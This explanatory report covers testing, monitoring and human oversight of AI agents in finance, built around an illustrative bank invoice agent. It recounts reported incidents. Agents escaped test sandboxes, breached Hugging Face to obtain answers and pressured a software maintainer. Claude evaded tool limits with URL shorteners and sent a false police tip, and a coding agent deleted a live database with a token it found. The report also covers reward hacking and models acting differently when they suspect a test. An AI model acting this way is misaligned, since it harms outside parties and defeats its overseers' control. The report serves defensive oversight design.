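Tests can miss rare failures. Suppose the invoice agent completes 300 test runs without a mistake. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of doing so. The bank can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, which at 10,000 payments a day could mean about 100 bad payments.

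After *n* clean runs, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*. To bring the limit down to one bad payment a day, the bank would need about 30,000 clean runs, or three days of invoices. Software could replay that many past invoices in the test environment, but people could not review every step.

These figures also hold only if the runs are independent and representative. Running 30 invoices ten times each produces 300 results but provides evidence about only 30 invoices. If none of them is a credit note, the test doesn't show how the agent handles credit notes. The calculation does not apply to fraud, because no sample of past invoices represents what an attacker will send next.

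### What recent studies found

Many published scores do not account for any of this. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers often report only the single-attempt success rate, too often base it on one run, and rarely say how many runs they made. *Agent Money Benchmark* is carefully graded, but its 1,872 scored runs cover 12 model configurations on 80 payment tasks and 76 research questions, so each configuration attempted each task or question only once.

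Several studies from 2026 did run each task more than once. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. *Bank-World* (2026) ran 25 banking tasks eight times each, and its figures below come from one of its two test settings.

| Study | Model | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* (20 runs) | Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
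| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |
| *Bank-World* (8 runs) | Sol | 80% | 32% |
| | Opus | 68% | 24% |
| | Grok | 80% | 4% |
| | Gemini | 76% | 0% |

The last column for the business tasks gives the estimated chance of 20 straight successes, averaged across tasks. The banking figures are direct counts. In both studies, the models could do most of the tasks, but not reliably. Counting the tasks a model completes at least once can hide differences in reliability. On the banking tasks, Grok and Sol tied on that measure, but Sol completed eight tasks on all eight attempts and Grok completed only one.

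*CFAgentBench* (2026) found a similar drop in construction finance, where agents handle billing and project accounts. On 40 tasks, the strongest of three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) succeeded 67% of the time on one attempt but 38% of the time on five in a row, even though the researchers used a setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. If every attempt at every task had an independent 67% chance of success, the model would have succeeded five times in a row only about 14% of the time, so the failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks. Performance was close to zero on tasks that required reconciling records between systems, which is most of what the illustrative invoice agent does.

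To see whether reliability is improving, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from τ-bench and from GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files. They found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over the 24 months, even though the models had become much more accurate. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models broke the rules of the customer-service desk less often, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

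Newer results suggest that this may be changing. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46.3% of single attempts but had only an 11.8% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 58.3% and 46.9%. It still failed often, but mostly on the same tasks each time, much like the agent that cannot handle foreign invoices. Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent model in the study, at 47.5%. These models came out too late for Rabanser and colleagues to include, and one benchmark does not establish a trend. Even so, a model with less than a 50% chance of completing a task 20 times in a row is not ready to pay invoices alone.

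None of these scores applies directly to a particular bank's agent. An agent built for one narrow job, with good tools and clear instructions, could do better than a general agent does on an unfamiliar benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. The bank has to measure its own agent, and the required score should depend on whether a person checks the work before it takes effect.

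### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that an agent behaves in the test as it would at work. But language models sometimes consider, in their written reasoning, whether they are being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, in the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks). If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its score will be too good.

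More realistic tests make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a tool that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often with this tool than with the standard version of the open-source software it was built on. AISI also compared its simulated tasks with records of real coding work by its own staff, to see whether models could tell them apart. The illustrative bank could do something similar by mixing test invoices with copies of real ones and avoiding obvious signs such as a supplier called "Test Company Ltd". It could also compare the agent's behaviour in the test and in the first stage of release, since a sudden change would suggest that the test had been a poor guide.

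A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave worse, if it concludes that nobody can be hurt. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, Claude was told during an outside partner's cybersecurity tests that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the open internet, so it could reach real systems. Its behavior is weak evidence of how it would treat a target it knew to be real.

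### When a test causes harm

In July 2026 two tests of cyber capabilities affected people and organisations outside the laboratory. In the UK test, AISI gave agents a security challenge on a simulated network and ran it 122 times across seven models. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most that the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

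In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI shut down the runs within an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, and AISI discovered the behaviour only because its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers.

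AISI traces the behaviour partly to the test's design. Some of the instructions contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. Nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. These explanations are incomplete, since in some runs an agent broke the limits even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. When AISI disclosed the incident, it had found only mixed evidence on how far the agent had believed that it was in a fictional test.

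The 122 runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts online, and later agents found and used them. AISI warns against treating its results as an estimate of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

OpenAI's test was supposed to be much more tightly sealed. The models had no direct internet access, though OpenAI had again removed the usual safeguards for the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had nevertheless got out and broken into Hugging Face to get the test answers from its live database. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's later technical report. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as login details, on OpenAI's own systems.

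An internal OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call looked into the alert and decided that the test did not need to stop. Axios also reports that OpenAI's training may have encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the original and copied the answer. It still received a reward because only the result was graded, which in effect taught the model to cheat.

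AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, unless that access is narrowly controlled. It is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also advises evaluators to limit in advance what a misbehaving agent could reach, so that safety does not depend on the agent's restraint. OpenAI's experience shows that evaluators also need a rule for when to stop a test. Without one, the people on call have to decide from scratch whether an alert is serious, and they may let the test continue because stopping it is disruptive.

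Testing the illustrative invoice agent would be far less dangerous than testing hacking skills with the safeguards off. Still, if one working password were left in the copied system, the agent could make a real payment during a test. Before the first run, the bank's staff should try to send a dollar from the test environment to an outside account and confirm that the transfer fails.

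## Monitoring an agent at work

Tests before release cover only the situations that testers thought of and the version of the agent they had at the time. Once the agent is working, the bank has to notice mistakes, ideally while it can still correct them. It needs to know which agent acted, what it did, how that differs from its usual behaviour and whether the difference matters. Someone then has to respond and report the incident. Detailed records are of little use unless someone looks at them, and whoever receives an alert needs to be able to tell which agent caused it.

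### Identifiers and records

The Financial Stability Board recommends in its June draft that firms give each agent its own identifier and document it. In the three-agent version of the invoice example, suppose all three agents log in to the bank's systems as "accounts-payable". If one changes a supplier's address, the database records only that accounts-payable did it. With separate identifiers, staff could identify the agent and cancel its access without shutting out the other two. The bank should also list a responsible person beside each identifier, so that whoever handles an alert knows whom to call.

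Identifiers don't help with agents the bank doesn't know it has. ZioSec, a company that tests the security of agents, told the Board that employees can now use simple tools to build agents with their own logins, and agents also arrive inside software the firm already buys. It argues that a firm has to find these agents before any other practice can work. ZioSec sells related services, but its point is hard to dispute.

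For each task, the Financial Stability Board suggests recording the agent's reasoning at each decision point, the tools and data it used, the final outcome, and how the agent interpreted success. The agent's view of success is useful mainly for comparison with other records. If the illustrative agent notes that it paid an invoice in full, but the payment system shows $1,840 instead of $18,400, staff can find an error they would miss with either record alone. The stated reasoning is weaker evidence, because it may not match how the model reached its decision.

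The action record should also show which versions of the model, instructions and permissions the agent was using. Any of these may have changed since the bank approved the agent, and without version details an investigator might spend days trying to reproduce an error on the wrong version. The bank should store the record where the agent cannot edit it.

### What normal behaviour looks like

The bank can build a baseline during the first stage of release. Staff might find that the invoice agent reads one supplier record at a time and searches for an amended order on 4% of invoices, or about 400 of the 10,000 it handles each day. If invoices were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 20, and a day with 460 searches would be unusual enough to investigate. Invoices arrive in batches, so the real spread would be wider, and the bank should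 measure it instead of relying on the formula.

The Financial Stability Board recommends paying particular attention to which tools and data an agent uses, because checking its outputs is not enough. If an agent paid every supplier correctly but also read the payroll database, comparing each payment with its invoice would reveal nothing wrong. An agent that queries databases it doesn't need, or opens more customer records than its task requires, may have drifted beyond its job or come under an attacker's control. An attacker might spend days reading records through the agent before moving any money, and the payments would look normal during that time.

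ZioSec reports, without giving figures, that most of the serious failures in its own tests appeared first in intermediate steps, such as unexpected tool calls, well before they affected the final output. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case that supports the general point. Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A reviewer who saw only the fetched page would have had little reason to object.

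Behaviour can also change gradually, which is known as drift. Data drift is a change in what the agent receives. If several suppliers adopt a new invoice format, for instance, the share of invoices the agent sends to a clerk might rise from 3% to 5%. Model drift is a change in how the agent handles the same material. After an update to its language model, the agent might start accepting small price differences it used to query.

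Daily totals alone may not show which kind of drift has occurred. The bank could replay the same 200 old invoices in its test environment every week, running each several times because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. If its decisions on these invoices change, the agent has changed, but if only the daily totals change, the cause is probably the incoming invoices. The bank should also keep its original baseline, because if it redefined "normal" every night from the previous week's data, an agent that skipped slightly more delivery checks each week might never look unusual.

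### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. Suppose the bank ran five agents as busy as the invoice agent, which takes 20 steps for each of 10,000 invoices a day. Together they would take 1,000,000 actions a day. Suppose also that 100 of these actions are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

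| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All actions | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Just under 1% of the alerts are real (99 of 10,098). If each alert took two minutes to assess, the day's alerts would take about 337 hours, a full day's work for 42 people. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 99% of the time. The Financial Stability Board recommends looking for reviewers who approve everything, and the bank could do this by mixing in some alerts it knows to be real.

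The example assumes a 0.01% rate of harm, but measured rates can be lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on its Mythos Preview model, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of its responses and behaving in a clearly dishonest way in less than 0.0002%. At a rate of 0.0002%, the detector would find about two real cases a day among 10,000 false alerts. These figures count only what the monitoring caught, so the true rates may be higher.

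For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 10,000, a hundredth of the rate in the example. With a stricter threshold, the detector would raise fewer false alerts but would usually miss more harmful actions.

A second check on the flagged actions is often more practical. If it kept 95% of the real alerts and only 2% of the false ones, reviewers would receive about 94 real alerts and 200 false ones, so nearly a third of what they reviewed would be real. The second check would also cause another five actions a day to be missed. The improvement depends on the second check using different evidence, since one that looked for the same signs would keep many of the same false alerts.

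The bank could also watch some actions more closely than others. If payments and changes to records made up a tenth of all actions and included all the harmful ones, running the original detector only on them would produce about 1,000 false alerts instead of 10,000. Staff could review the agents' database reads in a weekly batch, because delays usually matter less for reads than for payments.

Some monitors block an action instead of just raising an alert, which makes false alarms more disruptive. If each invoice takes 20 steps and each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of invoices would stop at least once (1 − 0.99^20). The bank would soon be under pressure to switch the monitor off. Automatic blocking is better suited to a few actions that are hard to reverse and easy to recognise.

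People who did not build the agent should assess its alerts, as the Financial Stability Board recommends to promote objectivity. These reviewers also need to know in advance which alerts require them to stop the agent. OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide this for themselves before the Hugging Face breach.

### Using AI to monitor AI

The main argument for automating the first review is the volume of actions. The Financial Stability Board accepts in its draft that monitoring may sometimes need to be continuous or "performed by AI", though the firm and its staff remain accountable. In a related arrangement, which the Board calls "AI-in-the-loop", AI raises alerts and people respond.

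In the invoice example, a second language model would receive the action record of each payment, the original documents and a written description of what the agent may do. It would look for skipped checks, unnecessary searches and payments that the documents don't support. Most records would go no further, but the model would pass suspicious ones to a clerk and mark the suspicious steps. Unlike a simple rule, it could flag an amendment to an order because it came from an email address nobody at the bank recognised.

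AI developers already use such systems on their own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes automated layers that start with activation probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal calculations, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates and then a human response. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), written for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reports gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of its most capable models.

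Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model that sorts behaviour into categories, which looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person, so it can act before any harm occurs. Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the records of recent tests. The monitors found no case in which a model broke out of a properly enclosed environment, but they did find configuration errors that models had used. Reviewing old records lets staff search for problems they didn't know about when the agent was running.

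### Whether the monitor is independent of the agent

An agent could also report its own uncertainty. In human-on-the-loop oversight, a person supervises the AI and steps in when needed. In one of the Board's examples, the person steps in when the AI's output has a low confidence score. Shankar Siva, a governance and risk adviser who responded to the consultation, objects that such a score is "the system's testimony about itself". If the system is wrong but reports high confidence, the score will not prompt the person to step in when the bank most needs it.

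Siva proposes asking whether three parts of an oversight arrangement are independent of the system: what prompts a person to look, the information that person receives, and the ability to interrupt the system. If any of these is not independent, the firm should treat the arrangement as part of the system and compensate for the weakness. The table applies his test to four arrangements for the illustrative invoice agent.

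| Arrangement | What prompts a check | What the person sees | What can stop the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for help when unsure | The agent's own score | The agent's summary | The agent, by waiting for a reply |
| A separate model reads the action record | Another model's judgement | Tool calls and original documents | The payment system, on the monitor's signal |
| A fixed rule holds payments to unknown accounts | A comparison with the supplier file | The invoice and the supplier file | The payment system |
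| A clerk rechecks a random sample | Chance | Original documents | Nothing, if the money has gone |

The agent's request for help fails all three parts of the test. Anthropic's experience supports Siva on this point. Anthropic reviewed incidents in which Claude reached real systems during cybersecurity tests and found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. A monitor that relied on Claude to report leaving the simulation would have been unreliable in these cases.

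Siva's objection is a good reason not to rely on confidence scores alone, but the scores are still useful. Suppose the invoice agent gets 200 invoices wrong in a day and gives 150 of them a low score. Checking the low-scoring invoices would catch those 150 errors. The bank would still need another way to find the other 50, which might include the most convincing frauds.

A separate model is a better monitor, provided that it reads the original evidence and not the agent's summary. It may still share the agent's weaknesses, particularly if both use the same underlying language model. Suppose the agent accepts 2% of forged amendments and the monitor misses 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both fail on 0.1% of forgeries. If every forgery that gets past the agent also gets past the monitor, both fail on 2%, and the monitor adds no protection. The bank can measure how often both fail by planting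 forgeries and counting how many get past both. Some of these should contain hidden instructions aimed at the monitor, since a real forged invoice might too.

Siva adds that if many firms relied on the same model for oversight, a flaw in it could weaken all their monitoring at once, which would be a concern for the wider financial system.

Fixed rules are the most independent check. A rule in the payment system can hold any payment to an account missing from the supplier file, however sure the agent is. But rules cover only what somebody anticipated, and agents can find ways around them, as Claude did with the URL shorteners. Rules work best at a point that every payment has to pass through.

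Random checks don't depend on anyone's suspicion, but they are a poor way to find rare events. If 100 actions in a million are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a one in ten chance of including any of them. The clerk would do better to review a mixture of random cases and cases that the detector almost flagged, since the almost-flagged ones are more likely to reveal what the detector is missing.

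For the invoice agent, a sensible combination would be fixed rules for payments and account changes, a separate model for everything else, and the agent's own score as an extra signal. This combination would satisfy most of Siva's test at a reasonable cost.

### The false police tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken several kinds of unintended action during evaluations and internal use. Besides using URL shorteners, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", meaning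 that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task.

In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a police page with a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) noted that the page contained no description. The website marked the message as spam, and it never reached investigators.

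Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026). Detection therefore took 72 days and notification another nine. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If the illustrative invoice agent sent one wrong payment of $18,400 a day and nobody noticed for 72 days, the bank would send out about $1.3 million.

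The instructions partly explain how the tip got through. Anthropic had barred Claude from signing in to sites, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal details and sending anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that looked only for breaches of those instructions might have let the tip through. Unusual behaviour was also hard to define because the agent was supposed to do something different on every page. It would be easier to define for a bank's invoice agent, which does much the same thing all day and has no reason to fill in a form on a police website.

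A firm also cannot count on outsiders to notice what its agents do. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune. Anthropic also disclosed the more serious cybersecurity incidents itself, on 30 July, after reviewing its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In those incidents, Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations between April and July 2026.

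Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. It is right to check the monitoring before restoring access, though a company whose product needs the internet could not easily do the same. The illustrative bank would have to let clerks pay suppliers while it repaired its monitoring.

### Who receives an incident report

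Inside a bank, an incident report would normally go to the agent's owner and the risk managers, and in serious cases to senior management. It should say which agent acted, what it did, when the problem began, when staff noticed, whom it affected and what has changed since. The delay before staff noticed is especially useful because it shows how well the monitoring works. People outside the bank who were harmed, or who could still prevent harm, need to hear sooner. If the invoice agent saved a false account number for the furniture supplier, the supplier and the receiving bank should know before the report is finished.

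The law already requires some incidents to be reported to authorities. The EU's digital resilience rules require financial firms to report major technology incidents to their supervisor, with a first notice no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of them. A 2021 rule from the US banking agencies gives banks 36 hours to report a computer-security incident that seriously disrupts their business. Both apply whether or not AI was involved. An outage that stopped the bank's payments for a day could qualify, but a single wrong payment of $18,400 almost certainly would not.

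Reporting rules written for AI focus on developers and on severe harm. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the AI Office. The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, so the high-risk rules would not require the bank's supplier to report the agent's errors. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The law's definition of these incidents mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the false police tip would probably fall outside it.

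Much reporting therefore remains voluntary. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving US government websites and notified each agency. It has also given METR wide-ranging access to investigate the cybersecurity incidents, initially for eight weeks. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, according to Fortune. These disclosures are valuable, but each company decides what to publish and in how much detail.

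The Financial Stability Board recommends that financial firms securely share information about incidents, near misses and unusual performance, for example through Information Sharing and Analysis Centres, where firms in one industry exchange warnings about threats. In 2025 it published a common format, FIRE, that firms can use to report operational incidents to several authorities without rewriting the report for each. A shared format could help supervisors compare agent failures across banks, but only if it records details such as the agent's permissions and the model it used.

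The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public online catalogue called the AI incidents monitor. Its entry on the cybersecurity incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), includes an AI-generated summary and a notice that the information does not represent the OECD's official views. The catalogue draws on news coverage, so it is a poor guide to how often agents fail. For example, it is unlikely to include a wrong payment that a bank quietly recovers.

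Near misses are the largest gap in these schemes. Most mandatory rules apply only after serious harm or disruption, so they would not cover a forged invoice that fooled the agent but was blocked by a fixed rule before the bank lost any money. Other banks using the same model would still want to know about it, because their payment systems may not have that rule. Supervisors could ask banks for a short, confidential summary of such cases every quarter, which would take much less work than a full report on each.

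## Human approval, limited access and the means to stop an agent

Monitoring often catches a mistake only after the agent has made it. A bank can prevent some mistakes by having a person approve certain actions first, and it can rule out others by not giving the agent the access it would need to make them. The bank also needs a way to stop the agent, even halfway through a task.

### Forms of human oversight

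The Financial Stability Board describes six common forms of oversight in its June draft, and a firm can combine them. The last column applies each to the invented invoice agent.

| Form | What people do | Where it suits | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision before it takes effect | Accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim | A clerk approves each payment |
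| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts that AI raises | The firm has many uses of AI to watch | A clerk checks payments that a second model flags |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when needed | Routine work with some hard cases, as with a customer-service chatbot | A clerk takes over disputed invoices |
| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Highly autonomous systems, such as agents | Managers decide that the agent may pay only suppliers on file |
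| Kill switch | Halt the AI or restrict what it does | Fast automated activity, such as algorithmic trading | Staff stop all the agent's payments |
| Contestability | Hear appeals and correct outcomes | Decisions about people, such as refused loans | A supplier appeals against a rejected invoice |

The draft recommends human-in-command oversight for agents, but managers who only set the limits will not notice an individual bad payment. Contestability depends on somebody complaining. A supplier will probably complain if the agent rejects its invoice, but may keep quiet if the agent pays it twice.

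These forms work only if the people involved have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene", as the draft puts it. A clerk who needs a manager's permission to hold a payment lacks the authority, and one whose bonus depends on the number of invoices cleared lacks the incentive. Firms that buy an agent should also check whether its design allows this kind of oversight, because some products may have no way to pause for approval.

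The right form can change over time. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms decide in advance what would make them move an agent from one form to another. In the illustration, the bank might let the agent send payments itself, but have it go back to drafting them if clerks reject more than 5% of those they review in a week.

### When an agent must ask

In its June draft, the FSB recommended that agents obtain approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside their original scope. In the final guidance, it also called for risk-based triggers and closer oversight of higher-risk uses. The Express Tribune attributes the change to feedback on the draft, growing interest among financial firms, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

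The FSB dropped the "synthetic employees" wording because agents do not reason like humans. That is also a good argument for explicit triggers. A new clerk who received an invoice for $40 million would ask somebody about it even without a rule requiring it. An agent might simply pay it, so the bank has to write down when the agent must ask.

An approval trigger is a condition fixed in advance under which an agent must stop and ask a person. If a clerk needs three minutes per payment, reviewing all 10,000 of the illustrative agent's daily payments takes 500 hours, or a full day's work for 63 people. Triggers that select 2% of the payments reduce this to 10 hours. The bank might choose the following triggers, counting each payment only once.

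| Illustrative trigger | Payments selected per day |
|---|---|
| Amount above $50,000 | 70 |
| Amount more than $1,000 above the original order | 60 |
| First payment to a supplier | 40 |
| Supplier's account number changed in the past 30 days | 30 |
| Total | 200 |

The furniture invoice for $18,400 would now go to a clerk, because it is $1,500 above the original order. The clerk would see the amendment that added four chairs and could ask the manager whether it was genuine.

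No person sees the other 9,800 payments before they go out. Their safety depends on how accurate the agent is, how well the bank chose its triggers, what limits apply to the agent's access, and whether monitoring finds errors in time to recover the money. A simple formula shows how much the approvals contribute:

errors stopped = all errors × share that meet a trigger × share that the reviewer recognises

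Suppose the agent makes 20 bad payments a day. If the bank chose 2% of payments at random for review, the clerk would see a bad one about twice a week. If triggers instead select half of the bad payments and the clerk recognises 70% of those, the clerk stops seven a day and the other 13 go out.

The bank can estimate how many errors its triggers miss by checking a random sample of the payments they don't flag. This is slow, since ten errors among 9,800 payments is about one in 1,000. A clerk who checked 100 payments a day would spend five hours a day on the task and find about one error every two weeks. After a few months, the bank would know roughly whether its triggers were in the right places.

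### Whether people catch bad proposals

Human approval has a favourable setting at one bank, where analysts approve each card-fraud rule that the bank's agent proposes. The agent monitors more than 80 million signals a day, according to a Taiwanese news report on the final guidance (葉, 2026, *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*).

The arrangement works at this scale because the analysts review rules instead of transactions, and a single rule can apply to a huge number of card payments. Analysts can also test a proposed rule on past transactions before approving it and withdraw it later if it blocks honest customers. The invoice agent's reviewers, however, approve one payment at a time and may be unable to undo it. The bank's fraud losses fell by more than 20%, but this doesn't show how much the analysts' approval contributed. Measuring that would require knowing how many bad rules they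 rejected and how many they let through.

Reviewers may not reliably catch a system's mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms for signs of cancer, using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. That group had only five radiologists, so its figures are rough, but expertise evidently did not remove the problem.

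In that experiment the suggestions were wrong far more often than a useful payment agent would be. Rarer errors may be harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If ten of the example clerk's 200 daily payments are bad, the rate is 5%, which is between the 1% and 50% used in the picture searches.

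Neither experiment involved payments. A clerk comparing an invoice with an order has firmer evidence than a radiologist looking at a faint shadow, so she may do better. But she does it all day and nearly every payment is fine, so she may miss a bad one. The bank should measure her performance with planted forgeries, just as it would test an automated monitor.

Stephen T, an independent fraud specialist who responded to the Board's consultation, warns that attackers might send many harmless-looking requests until reviewers approve by reflex, and then send a harmful one. A sudden rise in approval requests is therefore worth investigating even if every request looks harmless.

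The Financial Stability Board recommends that firms reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions and study when reviewers overrule the AI. If reviewers overrule an agent constantly, the agent probably needs fixing.

Ramasamy Seranthaiya, an architect at Amazon's cloud business who responded in a personal capacity, proposes minimum conditions for meaningful review. Reviewers must be able to see what the system did not consider, retrace the decision from the original evidence, and intervene in the time they have. These conditions are useful because a bank can check whether its reviews meet them. If the illustrative clerk's screen shows only "Order matched, pay $18,400", the review fails the first two. A better screen would show the amendment, the email address that sent it, the delivery note and any check that the agent skipped. If the number of selected payments doubled and the bank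 hired nobody, the clerk would have 90 seconds instead of three minutes to review each payment and intervene.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Limits on access protect payments that nobody reviews, and they still work when a reviewer makes a mistake. The basic principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The Financial Stability Board applies this principle to agents and any sub-agents they create.

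An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows what can happen without such controls. In April 2026 a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live service. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it. In an unrelated file it found an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, for the company's cloud provider. It used the token to delete a storage volume that held the live database.

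Nobody had given the agent the token, but the agent could read the file that held it, and the token could delete live data. Either keeping the token out of the agent's reach or issuing one that could not delete anything would have prevented the loss. Brinsa objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word does not explain how the agent got the power to cause harm. He is right that the permissions deserve as much attention as the agent's behaviour, since the company can control them directly.

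The June draft mentions systems that grant, change or withdraw permissions in real time according to context. In the illustration, the agent might receive permission to pay the furniture supplier $18,400 only after the payment system confirms that all three required checks ran. The permission would expire once the agent used it.

The final guidance introduces the term "least agency", which 葉 describes as giving an agent only the permissions and access its assigned task needs. On that description, it is very close to least privilege.

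For agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' funds, the Financial Stability Board suggests further controls, such as requiring a person's approval, or dual authorisation, in which two parties must approve, for transactions above a certain value. If each of two reviewers misses 30% of bad payments and they work independently, both miss only 9%. But if the second reviewer assumes the first has already looked carefully, the figure could stay close to 30%.

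Firms can also deny agents any access to payment systems, so that an agent prepares a payment but a person has to execute it. This is the strictest of these controls, though at high volumes it offers less protection than it seems to. If a member of staff at the illustrative bank released the day's payments in 20 batches of 500, they could not examine every payment before releasing it, so they would check little more than each batch's total.

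The $50,000 review trigger in the illustration limits the size of each unreviewed payment but not their total. A fraudster who wanted $120,000 could avoid review by sending three invoices for $40,000 each. The bank also needs limits on what the agent can pay each supplier per week and in total per day.

Where the limits operate matters as much as their size. If the bank sets a $50,000 payment limit only in the agent's instructions, hidden text in a forged invoice might persuade the agent to pay more. Stephen T recommends fixed rules in separate software, outside the environment where the model runs, so that the agent cannot exceed them whatever its reasoning. These rules could include spending caps, lists of permitted recipients and limits on the rate of payments. Permissions can block prohibited actions in the same way. For example, if the agent has no permission to edit account numbers,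 a prompt cannot make it change them.

He adds that the firm must protect the limit settings and apply the same limits to every payment channel. A limit offers little protection if someone can quietly change it. If the caps covered only bank transfers and the invoice agent could also use a company card, an attacker would use the card.

Tight limits also leave more work for people. Without access to past amendments, the agent in the example would have had to send the furniture invoice to a clerk. The best powers to restrict are those that the agent rarely needs and that could do great damage, such as deleting records. Removing read access to purchase orders is riskier than keeping it, because the agent needs it to check invoices.

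### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

A kill switch lets people halt an agent or restrict what it does. The Financial Stability Board includes both complete shutdown and a gradual handover from autonomous to human operation in the term. Choosing between them is harder with an agent than with a model that only returns a score, because an agent may have already changed several systems and be about to change more.

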